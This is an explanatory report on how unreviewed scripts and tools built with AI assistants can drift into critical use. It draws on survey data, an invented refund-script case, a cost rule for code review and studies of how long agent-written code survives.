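# Unreviewed throwaway tools made by AI assistants that become critical infrastructure

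## What throwaway artifacts are and why their later use matters

A throwaway artifact is a script, dashboard, spreadsheet or small tool that someone makes for a short or minor purpose, with no plan to maintain it. People who work with computers have made such things for decades. The developer Burke Holland's typical examples are a script that copies files, a rough utility that pulls in some data, and a script that makes thumbnails from videos. AI assistants, programs that carry out requests in ordinary language, have made this work much faster and opened it to people who cannot program. Slater-Robins reports in *The new shadow IT* (2026) that office staff can now build an entire application in an afternoon.

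If the maker of a throwaway artifact runs it once and deletes it, a mistake in it usually does little harm, and few people would think it worth checking. Mistakes matter more when the artifact stays in use, because a great deal may come to depend on code that no person has ever read. A script can run for a second week, pick up users its maker never met, and end up supplying a number to a budget or an input to another program, often without anyone having decided that it should.

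### Prototypes, legacy systems and products

A throwaway artifact differs from a prototype, a legacy system and a product built for release. A prototype is a rough, partial version of a program that a team builds to learn whether a fuller version is worth building, or how it should work. Its makers expect a successor, while the maker of a throwaway artifact expects nothing to follow because the artifact already does its whole small job. A legacy system is an old system that an organisation still relies on and finds hard to change, and it may well have started as a carefully tested product. A product built for release has intended users from the start and somebody assigned to maintain it.

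A throwaway artifact that survives long enough can become a legacy system, and with AI-written code this may happen quickly. *Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026) quotes a practitioner, Piccoli, who says that when a coding agent makes detailed design decisions without communicating them, the software "becomes legacy immediately upon creation", since neither the developer nor the agent has gained an understanding of it. Treude's term "disposable" is narrower than "throwaway" and covers code that agents routinely rewrite from scratch while the system around it remains in place. A throwaway artifact usually has no such system around it, and no written requirements or tests from which to rebuild it.

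Both people and AI assistants can write either disposable or durable code. *Disposable Code Is Here to Stay* (2025), an essay by the engineer Charity Majors for Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, separates the two by the standards the makers build to and the upkeep they intend. Nine months later, in *What Handcrafted Servers Taught Us About Handcrafted Code*, Majors said that half the essay was no longer true. Sorting code by its intended upkeep is still useful because it separates what the maker had in mind from what the code now does for people, which are easy to confuse.

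Treude reports a scale, proposed by the engineer Kanat-Alexander in October 2026, that helps with the second of these. It rates software from disposable to durable on four factors: how bad a failure would be, how many people and systems depend on the software, what a rewrite would cost, and what maintenance costs. The first two depend largely on the software's surroundings, so they can increase even if the code never changes. The label "throwaway" reflects what the maker intended at the time, so it can't be used to judge how bad a failure would be today.

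### What assistants make, and what review adds

Early AI coding tools worked like autocomplete. An article in Lawfare gives the example of GitHub Copilot, which suggested lines of code while the programmer stayed in charge of the writing. Copilot now also has an "agent mode" that can generate, test and run code. A coding agent is an assistant that takes many steps alone. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that work through entire codebases and propose changes with very little human involvement. In one public project, a compiler from the AI company Anthropic, the assistant Claude made 3,957 contributions and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. Liu and colleagues think people are unlikely to thoroughly review all the code that arrives at such a pace.

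Someone who never looks at code sees the same ability as a set of finished products. Anthropic's help page *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* says users can ask Claude for dashboards, documents, spreadsheets and small interactive tools, among other things. Anthropic calls all of these "artifacts", whether or not the maker plans to keep them. On paid plans, artifacts can store up to 100 megabytes of data between sessions, and they can read from and write to a user's other apps, such as Slack or Google Calendar. Sharing them is free for the maker, whether 10 people or 10,000 use them. A tool made in a short chat can therefore hold data, connect to other apps and have many users by the end of the day.

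**Review** is a check of the artifact by a person or system other than its maker, before others rely on it. In software companies it usually takes the form of code review. By Google's own account, an engineer who changes code there sends a colleague the lines that differ from the existing version. The colleague comments and the engineer revises until the colleague marks the change "looks good to me". An owner of that part of the code and someone qualified in the programming language's style must also approve the change, although in most reviews one person fills all three roles. Google requires this for almost every change, however small, and accepts that it slows work down.

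In code review, Google puts more weight on making sure that another engineer can understand the code than on catching bugs. The comments exchanged during review also stay on file as a record of why the code looks as it does. So when a script skips review, it misses a check for bugs, and no second person learns how it works.

**Vibe coding** means making software by describing it to an AI model and accepting the code with little or no reading. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025 and called the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, argues that the term should not cover AI-written code that a developer has reviewed, tested and can explain to someone else, which he considers ordinary software development. Willison likes vibe coding and encourages beginners to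 try it when the stakes are low, but he advises anyone making something that other people might use to ask a more experienced person to look at it first.

Software is **in production** when people use it for real work, not while its developers are still writing or trying it out. A company with a formal process can say exactly when a product went into production. A script on a laptop goes into production without a formal release, the first time anyone acts on its output.

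### An invented example: the refund script

In this invented example, an analyst at an American retailer needs last month's refund total for a meeting. The figures are in three files, one each from the website, the shops and the telephone sales team. The analyst asks an AI assistant for a script that adds them up. The script opens each file, sums the "amount" column and prints one total, which looks about right. The total is correct only if every amount is in US dollars, which is true that day.

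The analyst's manager likes having the figure, so the analyst starts running the script every Monday. In the third month a colleague copies the script so they can produce the figure when the analyst is on holiday. The colleague soon tires of running it by hand and schedules an office computer to run the copy at six each Monday morning and write the total into a shared spreadsheet. The finance team finds the spreadsheet and links its cash forecast to the cell containing the total. In the ninth month the analyst leaves the company.

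In the twelfth month the retailer begins selling to Canada, and the website's file now lists Canadian refunds in Canadian dollars, in the same column as the rest. If these refunds come to 200,000 Canadian dollars a week and the exchange rate is 70 US cents, they are worth 140,000 US dollars. The script counts them as 200,000, so the forecast overstates refunds by 60,000 US dollars every week. The script doesn't crash, and the weekly total still looks plausible because it is normally a couple of million dollars. Over a thirteen-week quarter the error adds up to 780,000 dollars, and the company has put off hiring because of it.

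### Terms for what happened to the script

The **stakes** of an artifact are the loss that would follow if it were wrong or stopped working, given how people use it now. On the refund script's first day, that loss would have been an awkward moment in a meeting. A **dependant** is a person, process or program that relies on the artifact's output. The script's first dependant was the manager, and the cash forecast became one later. An artifact is **critical**, or load-bearing, when its failure or error would cause a serious loss to its dependants. The refund script was critical by the time of the Canadian sales, though the exact month it became so is debatable.

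**Drift** is a rise in an artifact's stakes that no one decided on or recorded. The colleague decided to schedule the script, and the finance team decided to link a cell, but nobody decided that the script was fit to support a cash forecast. That would have been a **promotion**, meaning a deliberate, recorded decision to accept an artifact for critical use. Not all engineers use the word this way. *Single-Use Software* (2026), an engineer's blog post, uses "promotion problem" for a sequence much like the one above, in which a throwaway script gets a second run, then an entry in a scheduler, then a request for a small feature. This report calls that sequence drift unless somebody makes and records a decision to accept the script for critical use.

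The currency assumption was a **latent error**, a mistake that does not show in ordinary use, and fifty Mondays of correct results did not reveal it. It was also **technical debt**, the future work that people create when they choose a quick solution over a sound one. *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a report on software for managing investments, introduced the comparison with debt. In the refund case, checking the currency would have taken a few minutes on the first day. A year later, someone has to find out which of two copies is running, work out what it does without the analyst's help, and correct a quarter's forecasts.

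**End-user computing** is an old and very large category of programs, including spreadsheets, that people who are not professional developers build for their own work. Conffab's *Disposable Code Is Here to Stay*, a short commentary on the Majors essay, suggests that non-professionals may have written most of the world's software, using spreadsheets and tools such as Visual Basic and Microsoft Access.

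**Shadow IT** means systems that staff build or adopt without the IT department's knowledge or approval. A spreadsheet that the department knows about and accepts is end-user computing but not shadow IT, while the scheduled refund script is probably both. *Shadow IT* (2023), guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that staff rarely act out of malice and usually turn to unofficial tools because they are struggling to finish a task with the official ones. It describes the danger as the organisation not knowing whether it faces no risk or a critical one.

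An **inventory** is a maintained list of an organisation's tools, with their owners and uses. NCSC's *Asset management* defines shadow IT partly by its absence from the processes that maintain such a list. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* takes its title from newer NCSC guidance about staff use of unapproved AI, and that sentence is the simplest argument for keeping an inventory. An inventory would have listed the retailer's refund script beside a departed employee's name, giving the retailer a reason to ask who now looks after it.

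### The argument in five premises

The worry about throwaway artifacts can take the form of an argument:

1. AI assistants make many artifacts that people leave unreviewed because the stakes are low.
2. Some of these artifacts stay in use.
3. Some of those that stay gain dependants, with no recorded decision that they should.
4. Many of them contain errors that use does not reveal.
5. Organisations often fail to notice that the stakes have risen.

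The conclusion is that oversight which fixes the amount of checking by the stakes at creation leaves some critical tools unchecked.

The premises are claims about how often things happen, and the size of the problem depends on all of them. In a made-up example, staff at a large company have assistants make 10,000 small tools in a year. One in ten is still in use a year later, which leaves 1,000. One in ten of those has become critical, which leaves 100. One in five of the critical tools contains a serious latent error, and the company overlooks half of these, which leaves ten dangerous tools. Even ten may be too many if each is like the refund script, but the number would fall close to zero if any one of the fractions did.

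Multiplying the fractions assumes that faulty tools are as likely to survive as sound ones, which may not be true. People drop tools that give obviously wrong answers, so regular use could weed out most of the faulty ones before anything important depended on them. This is why Premise 4 covers only errors that use does not reveal.

Premise 3 also doesn't fully support the conclusion, because it is about tools that gain dependants, while the conclusion is about critical tools. A script with forty users isn't critical if each of them would lose only five minutes when it broke. The conclusion follows only if some of the dependants stand to lose a lot.

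Unlike the other premises, premise 4 is not needed for the conclusion as worded, because an organisation could have critical tools that nobody had checked even if every one of them happened to be correct. Premise 4 matters because hidden errors make unchecked tools more harmful. Without such errors, those who depend on the tools would still be exposed to a breakdown, but few of the tools would be producing wrong numbers unnoticed.

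The problem is an arrangement in which nobody reassesses the script after the analyst's first judgement. The conclusion doesn't imply that people should review everything when they make it, because all five premises could hold even if the analyst judged the script correctly on the first day.

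## Why people skip review, and when that is a mistake

Premise 1 is that AI assistants make many artifacts that people leave unreviewed because the stakes are low. Some of the most direct evidence comes from *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), an AI company's study of its own staff. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about how they use Claude. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff working with its coding agent, Claude Code, from February and August 2025.

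### Tools that nobody would have built by hand

The staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Their examples included interactive data dashboards, exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand, and what one employee called "small tools that help accomplish another task faster". In the transcripts, 8.6% of the tasks addressed minor annoyances, for example by building a tool to chart performance or adding a terminal shortcut.

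Interviewees tended to hand over work that was easy to check, self-contained, boring or low-stakes. One said that throwaway debugging or research code "goes straight to Claude". This is close to what premise 1 describes, although the 27% isn't a measure of throwaway tools, since it also covers documentation, testing and scaling up existing projects. More than half of the staff said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, and many described checking what Claude produced, especially when the stakes were high.

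The 27% is also a rough estimate. It comes from Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, which offered five answers, each spanning 20 percentage points. Respondents had to guess how much of the work nobody would otherwise have done. The first question asked for their name, so Anthropic employees were rating their own company's product without anonymity. The strongest models they had were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are now more than a year old.

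METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, found a similar pattern when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR had expected such a gap because people take on tasks that AI has made easy even when the results are worth little, such as a researcher quickly building an interactive dashboard that matters little to the project. These figures are also self-reported, and in an earlier METR study people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points.

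*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, a third of them non-developers, a third novices and a third professionals. Small scripts and automation were the most common use, at 62%. It therefore seems safe to say that assistants make a great many small tools, but it is harder to say how many of those tools anyone checks.

### How much checking people do

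Three surveys suggest that about half of professional developers routinely check AI-written code. Sonar surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), and 48% completely agreed that they always check such code before adding it to a project. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it has a commercial interest in finding that code goes unchecked, but the other two surveys give similar figures. In a survey by Fawzy and colleagues, about 45% of professionals said they always check. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 52% said they carefully review most or all of the code.

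These figures probably overstate review, because a developer who reads a script they asked an agent to write is still reviewing their own work. When Wu and colleagues asked how respondents review agents' code, only 21% said they relied on another developer and 12% on another AI tool.

People who can't program probably check less. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, non-developers were the only group in which anyone reported never checking the code before using it. Nearly half of them never wrote code without AI, so running the code may have been the only way many of them could judge it. The group had only 54 people, so the survey is weak evidence about office staff in general.

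There is also some evidence that people question an assistant less when it is making something for them. *The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, about 12% of which produced an artifact. In those conversations, users gave more detailed instructions but were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. The refund script failed because of missing context, since nobody told the assistant that the files might one day hold a second currency. Anthropic suggests that finished-looking output may discourage questions, but notes that people may test an artifact after the conversation ends, where its researchers can't observe them.

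### Whether low stakes are the reason

People often say they check more carefully when the stakes are higher. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 designers, engineers, product managers and others, held in May and June 2025. The participants trusted AI most for early prototypes and personal projects, and much less for software in production, particularly where it handled payments, logins or live data. One participant liked how an AI-built interface looked but refused to put it in front of a large audience because it had not had any real security checks or code reviews.

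In interviews for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), several developers said they review code bound for production more strictly than internal or experimental code. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they require additional human review for high-risk changes.

This is sensible, and it works as long as someone notices when a tool moves from prototype to production. A product team knows when it is about to release an app to the public. The refund script never had a release, so nothing would have prompted someone following the same policy to apply the stricter standard. Published advice offers little help with the transition. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of academic and practitioner sources, lists when a prototype may be promoted to production among the questions its sources leave unanswered.

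Evidence also suggests that people match their care to the stakes less closely than they say. Wu and colleagues asked how much independence developers give their agents in 11 kinds of work, from writing documentation to security. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. The kind of work is only a rough measure of the stakes, since a test can cover something trivial or something vital. But 65 respondents worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of agent action, such as running a risky command, they reported approving the action without close review more often than other developers did. Approving an action is different from reviewing code, so this doesn't show that they read code carelessly, but it does make it hard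 to believe that high stakes reliably lead to careful checking.

Some code goes unreviewed because there is too much of it. In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents write. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites vendors' figures showing a 31.3% rise in proposed code changes that teams accepted without review. Osmani's explanation is that reviewers fell behind, and accepting unread code became normal without anyone deciding to stop reviewing.

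Premise 1 is therefore right that much of this work goes unreviewed, but only partly right about why. The reason affects what would fix the problem. A developer who skipped review because a script was unimportant has a reason to review it once it becomes important. An office worker who skipped review because they can't read code still won't be able to read it a year later, and a team that was too busy may still be too busy.

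### A rule for when review pays

Skipping review is often the right choice, and a simple calculation shows when. Let p be the chance that the artifact contains a serious defect, d the chance that review finds the defect if there is one, L the loss if the defect stays in, and c the cost of the review. Review prevents the loss only if the defect exists and the reviewer finds it, so on average it saves p × d × L. It pays when

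p × d × L > c.

In a hypothetical case, reviewing a small script takes an hour of a colleague's time, which costs $60. There is a 20% chance that the script contains a serious defect and a 60% chance that the colleague would find it. If the defect would cost $50, perhaps because somebody has to redo a chart, review saves 0.2 × 0.6 × $50, or $6 on average. That is less than the review costs, so the maker is right to skip it. At these probabilities, review is worth paying for only if the defect would cost more than $500.

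Now suppose there is a 2% chance that the script stays in use and its defect costs $50,000, and a 98% chance that the loss is still $50. The expected loss is 0.98 × $50 + 0.02 × $50,000, or $1,049, and review is worth about $126. Skipping review is now a mistake, even though the script is the same and will almost certainly never matter. The table shows how easily the answer changes.

| Invented case | p | d | Expected loss from a defect | Value of review | Worth $60? |
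|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loss is always $50 | 0.2 | 0.6 | $50 | $6 | No |
| 2% chance of a $50,000 loss | 0.2 | 0.6 | $1,049 | $126 | Yes |
| 0.5% chance of a $50,000 loss | 0.2 | 0.6 | $300 | $36 | No |
| 2% chance, but the reviewer finds one defect in five | 0.2 | 0.2 | $1,049 | $42 | No |

With the original p and d, skipping review becomes a mistake when the chance that the script ends up in a role where a fault would cause the large loss exceeds about 0.9%. Hardly anyone could tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance while writing a script for a meeting, and most people would round both down to zero. That does little harm for one script, but a department that makes a thousand such scripts a year, each with a 2% chance, should expect about twenty of them to end up in roles where a fault would cause the $50,000 loss.

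The low detection rate in the last row may be realistic for some defects. A colleague who checked the refund script on its first day would have found a correct total, and would have had to foresee Canadian sales a year ahead to object. A reviewer who is good at finding existing errors can still be poor at anticipating later ones, which may cause most of the large losses.

The rule does not include the time spent making the tool. An hour's review seems reasonable for a script that took two days to write and absurd for one that took five minutes, but the writing time has no bearing on how much an error would cost. As assistants make tools faster to produce, people may skip more reviews because the review now takes longer than the work itself. Cheaper review would have the opposite effect. If an automated check cost less than $6 and found defects as reliably as the colleague, it would be worth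 running even in the first case.

The maker and the organisation can also put different numbers into the same rule. The analyst has to spend time and ask for favours to get a review, while most of the later loss falls on the finance team and the company. An analyst who counts only the risk of an awkward meeting will skip review, and by that measure will be right. The rule also leaves out the benefit of a second person learning how the tool works.

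In practice, a maker could estimate only c with much confidence. The chance that a script becomes critical depends on how long throwaway work stays in use and how it gains dependants, which the next two sections examine. Later sections on spreadsheets and AI-written code bear on p and d. The rule also assumes that review can happen only when the tool is created, but waiting until its use changes may take less effort if somebody notices the change.

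### Christiano's low-stakes condition

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The system may behave badly for a while when it encounters something new, but its developers can correct it before anything irreversible happens.

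Christiano wanted to split a hard problem in two. If the stakes are low, developers needn't foresee every dangerous situation, because they can train the system on the situations that arise. They then mainly need to find a good objective to train it towards, and can treat preventing sudden catastrophes as a separate problem.

In the formal version, a system makes T decisions in sequence. ρ (rho) is the most that any one decision can change the expected value of everything that follows, assuming the system acts as intended from then on. The delay k is the number of decisions that pass before retraining can take account of new data. The goal is to keep the system's total shortfall, compared with a well-aligned system, at most proportional to ρ × k × √T. Going from 100 decisions to 10,000 therefore makes the permitted shortfall ten times larger in total but ten times smaller per decision. Christiano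 adds that the bound is meaningful only if ρ × k, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

This scheme doesn't fit throwaway scripts well, because retraining the assistant doesn't fix the scripts it has already written. The refund script would keep running with the same error even if a better model wrote better scripts from then on.

One way to apply the condition is to treat writing the script as a single decision. Christiano's ρ covers all of a decision's expected consequences, so the chance of a large later loss counts from the start. In the invented case above, a defect has an expected cost of $1,049 on the first day, even though the tool's current use puts only $50 at risk. A big company could reasonably treat $1,049 as small and accept an occasional $50,000 loss among thousands of useful scripts, unless one faulty script might ruin it.

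The other way is to treat each Monday's total as a decision. Then ρ is the harm that one wrong total can do, and k is the number of Mondays before somebody notices and repairs the script. At first both were small, because the total went to one manager and the analyst was there to fix the script. A year later, a wrong total could do more harm because the cash forecast relied on it, and errors were harder to correct because the analyst had left.

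A script that was harmless when written does not automatically stay low-stakes. It still meets Christiano's condition if no single error can do great harm and somebody is likely to catch and fix mistakes before the losses mount. Even then, Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate through many small changes, each harmless alone, if people can't understand what the AI is doing. The warning was about AI systems gradually steering society off course, but a company that runs on hundreds of small scripts nobody has read faces a milder version of the same problem.

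## How long throwaway work stays in use

Premise 2 is that some of these artifacts stay in use. A small share is enough to matter, because tools that last pile up while the rest disappear. Suppose a department makes 100 small tools every week, drops 95 of them after a week and uses the other five for two years. After two years, the tools in use in any week are that week's 95 short-lived ones and 520 long-lived ones, five from each of 104 weeks. The makers could truthfully say that their tools rarely last, since only 5% do, but that 5% accounts for about 85% of the tools in use.

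It is hard to find out what share of throwaway tools stay in use. Some researchers have measured how long AI-written code lasts in public software projects, and others have asked office workers how long their spreadsheets last. Both kinds of evidence are relevant, but neither measures throwaway tools directly.

### How researchers measure the survival of code

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for studying how long it takes until something happens. Research on code usually applies it to single lines, measuring the time from when a project **merges** a line, or accepts it into its main version, until somebody changes or deletes it. Correcting one character usually counts as a change.

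Researchers have to stop watching at some point, and many lines are still unchanged when they do. Such a line is "censored": nobody knows how long it will last, only that it has lasted so far. A survival curve shows the estimated share of lines still unchanged after each length of time. It starts at 1, and each time some lines change, the standard method (the Kaplan–Meier estimator) multiplies it by

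1 − d/n,

where d is the number of lines that change at that point and n is the number that were unchanged and still under observation just before.

If two of ten lines change on day 10, the survival curve falls to 80%. Two of the other eight joined the project late and are only 20 days old when the study ends, so they are censored at that age. That leaves six lines under observation. When one of them changes on day 30, the curve falls to 80% × 5/6, or about 67%. Counting the two censored lines as survivors would have given 70%, and excluding them 62.5%.

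A **hazard ratio** compares the rates at which two groups of lines change, counting only lines that haven't changed yet. If 2 in every 1,000 such human-written lines change on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 for AI-written code means that 1.6 in every 1,000 AI-written lines change that day, so the AI-written lines tend to last longer. A ratio of 1.5 means that 3 in every 1,000 change, so they tend to be replaced sooner. A ratio that sounds large can make a modest difference to how much code is left. If these rates held for 100 days, about 82% of the human-written lines would still be unchanged, compared with 85% of the AI-written lines at a ratio of 0.8 and 74% at a ratio of 1.5.

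Researchers usually give each ratio with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of values that fit the data. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference between the groups.

### Whether AI-written code is disposable

The suspicion that AI-written code soon gets replaced comes in large part from GitClear, a software-analytics company. It looked at about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that "churn", the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks of writing them, was rising as AI assistants spread. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), GitClear couldn't reliably tell which code came from AI, so it compared the period before Copilot with the period after. Other changes in software development over those years could also have affected the result.

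In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested this suspicion as the "disposable code hypothesis", that projects merge agents' code quickly but modify or delete it soon afterwards. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests (proposed sets of changes) in 215 public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They tracked the lines until the end of 2025, which meant at least five months for each line. Some projects rewrite their code far more often than others, so they compared agents' lines only with human-written lines in the same project.

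The hypothesis failed. By the end of the study, developers had changed 28.0% of the agent-written lines and 34.5% of the human-written ones. The hazard ratio was 0.83, with an interval from 0.75 to 0.93.

Most of the difference came from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mainly Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, whose ratio was 0.76. Devin, offered by its maker as an autonomous engineer for whole tasks, had a ratio of 0.95, which the researchers could not distinguish from that of human code. In the first two weeks, the period GitClear had measured, agents' code and human code changed at almost the same rate, but after 90 days the ratio for all agents was 0.65.

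These figures weight every pull request equally, however many lines it adds. Rahman and colleagues explain why with an invented project that has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which are reformatted a week later, and the others add ten lines each, which are never changed. The reformatting affects 91% of the lines but only 1% of the pull requests. When the researchers weighted every line in their own data equally, the ratio for agents' code moved to 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20, so the advantage was no longer clear. For small scripts, weighting pull requests equally is probably the better guide, because a few enormous changes can't dominate the result.

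How long code lasts also depends on where it sits. The gap shrank by about a quarter when the researchers accounted for the files' history and type. They also tried to predict which files developers would later modify. A simple model using only a file's size and how often it had changed in the past three months scored 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best models based on the words in the code scored 0.70. Code in a frequently edited file tends to get modified, whatever it contains, while a standalone script in a folder that nobody edits could stay unchanged for years.

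### How much the method matters

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the same team (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how far its earlier result depended on its methods. The team ran 88 versions of the analysis on the same 215 projects, half for the supervised agents and half for Devin. The versions differed in choices on which reasonable researchers disagree, such as whether to count lines or pull requests and whether renaming a variable counts as a change.

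| Agents' code compared with human code | Lasts longer | No clear difference | Changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Devin | 1 | 40 | 3 |

For the supervised agents, the choice of method affected the size of the difference but rarely its direction, and the estimated ratio was below 1 in 42 of the 44 versions. Copilot accounts for most of this result, so it is weak evidence that supervised AI code in general outlasts human code.

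Devin's result is much less stable. Compared with human code across all the projects, its hazard ratio was 0.90 when every line counted once, 1.19 when every pull request did, and 1.56 when every block of consecutive lines did. One pull request holds 41.7% of Devin's lines, and developers had changed only 4.8% of the lines in it. When the researchers kept only pull requests they could follow for at least eight months, that one dropped out along with many others, and the ratio per line rose to 1.70.

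The results depended most on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. One edit can change thousands of lines in a project at once, so those lines aren't thousands of separate pieces of evidence. When Rahman and colleagues deliberately treated them as separate, they found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of the 22 comparisons across projects. When they accounted for how the lines were grouped, they found this in only 3, about as many as when they shuffled the labels at random.

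None of the 22 comparisons within the same projects showed a difference for Devin. But only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, and the researchers estimate that with so few they could reliably have detected only a ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13. Devin's code could be changing twice as fast as human code, and these comparisons might miss it.

Methods for detecting whether a line has changed can be wrong. Some track a line by its number in the file, so adding one line at the top can make every line below look different. After checking about 300 lines by hand, the team estimated that tracking by line number was right in only 36% of the cases where it reported a change, compared with 99% for tracking the line itself.

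### The rival studies

The conflict between published studies looks less serious given how much depends on method. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed code in 182 public projects from May 2025 to May 2026. 75.8% of agent-written lines survived, compared with 65.6% of human-written lines. These raw shares overstate how well the agents' lines last, because those lines were newer on average and had less time to change. When Xia and Miller adjusted for age and compared code within the same project, the hazard ratio was 1.11, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.45.

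That estimate is above 1 and the one in *Will It Survive?* is 0.83, but their intervals overlap. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data, they also found no clear difference. Xia and Miller did find that agents' lines of code received more bug fixes, but that reflects defects more than how long code lasts.

Popescu and colleagues reached the least favourable conclusion about agents. As Rahman and colleagues describe the study, it covered five agents and checked whether the lines in the first batch of each pull request were still unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. Human-written batches stayed unchanged more often than those of every agent, though the differences were small. Three weeks is a short period, and *Will It Survive?* had found no advantage for agents in the first two weeks either. When Rahman and colleagues made a similar comparison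 with their own data, human lines outlasted those of Claude Code, Devin and Cursor, but not those of Codex or Copilot. When they compared code only within the same projects, the only remaining difference was that Copilot's code lasted longer than human code.

Averages also hide large differences between projects. In one project that Rahman and colleagues studied, developers had changed 17% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93% of those written by humans. In another, they had changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of the human ones. How much of the code gets changed appears to depend more on the project than on who or what wrote it.

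These studies give little support to the idea that AI-written code disappears soon after a project accepts it. In the follow-up by Rahman and colleagues, about four-fifths of the lines written by AI agents were still unchanged at the end of 2025. People who skip review because they expect the code to be gone soon can't count on that once it enters a shared project.

### What spreadsheet users report

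Spreadsheets are closer to throwaway tools, since office workers make them for their own purposes and often keep them private. Baker, Powell and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of Characteristics and Practices amongst Spreadsheet Users*, analysed answers from 1,597 people, many of them business-school graduates. They asked 165 of the least experienced users and 175 of the most experienced how long their spreadsheets lasted.

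| | Least experienced | Most experienced | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create spreadsheets that often become "permanent assets" | 2.3% | 47.4% | 15.7% |
| Typical lifetime | Under a year, for 56.2% | Over a year, for 70.4% | |

The percentages in the top row, such as 15.7%, are shares of people, not of spreadsheets. Someone who makes 200 spreadsheets a year and sees five become permanent might well say this happens "often". People can probably answer the question in the bottom row more accurately, though they may think first of the files they still use and forget those they abandoned within a day.

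The gap between the two groups also comes partly from how Baker and colleagues defined them. To count as most experienced, a person had to be highly expert, normally build models of more than 10,000 cells and describe spreadsheets as critical to their job. People who meet those criteria are likely to make files that last. The survey therefore can't show whether skill makes a spreadsheet last or whether skilled people get the work that an organisation needs for longer.

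In 2008, a beginner could rarely have built the kind of large spreadsheet model that experts built, but an AI assistant can now build one for them. If spreadsheets last because they are large and useful, more of the beginners' tools may become permanent than the 2.3% suggests. Assistants may change little if spreadsheets last because experts hold jobs with long-running tasks.

In a smaller survey of fairly ordinary users, about half said the spreadsheets they created typically lasted at least a year. Thorne and Hancock (2019), in *A Case Study of Spreadsheet Use within the Finance and Academic Registry*, questioned 39 staff in two offices of a British higher education institution. About 70% of those who described their experience with spreadsheets said they had little or only some. When asked how long their spreadsheets typically lasted, 11% said a week or less, 38% said a few weeks or months,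 35% said one to two years, and 16% said longer.

Premise 2 requires only that some tools last, and these answers are enough to support it for spreadsheets. In the first section's made-up company, one tool in ten was still in use after a year. Neither survey can confirm that figure, because both asked people about their habits instead of tracking individual files. But if half the staff in two ordinary offices typically make spreadsheets that last a year, one in ten doesn't look like an exaggeration. The same is less certain for scripts and dashboards made by an AI assistant. Making a replacement now takes minutes, so people may abandon tools sooner, or they may make so many that more of them last.

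### The difference between survival and use

Thorne and Hancock also scanned the institution's shared drives and found 228,704 spreadsheets for about 1,000 staff. The two offices they surveyed had 78,317, or more than 1,500 for each of their 50 employees. Most respondents used between two and five spreadsheets a week. Even if all 50 employees used ten different ones each, that would be 500 files, less than 1% of those stored. Some of the rest would be used only once a quarter or once a year, but the researchers thought a large share were probably not in active use, although they had no accurate way to tell which.

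The code studies have the same problem, because an unchanged line might be essential or forgotten. By the end of the refund example, one copy of the script fed the cash forecast while the analyst's original sat idle. Nobody had edited either copy, so a survival analysis would have counted every line in both as surviving. People may also rely continuously on a program whose lines never last long because an agent rewrites it from scratch every month.

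An unchanged line in a busy public project suggests that people have worked on the code around it and seen no need to alter it. In the follow-up study, people made 88% of the later edits to agents' code, so somebody was maintaining these projects. A private script may go unedited simply because no one is responsible for it.

The projects in these studies also differ from throwaway work because of how they were selected. Rahman and colleagues started with 116,211 projects that had received code from agents. They wanted established software, so they removed projects without a licence, a published release or at least two contributors, along with many of the smallest and least active. A weekend experiment or a one-person script would have failed several of these tests. They also studied only code that a project had accepted, usually after some form of review.

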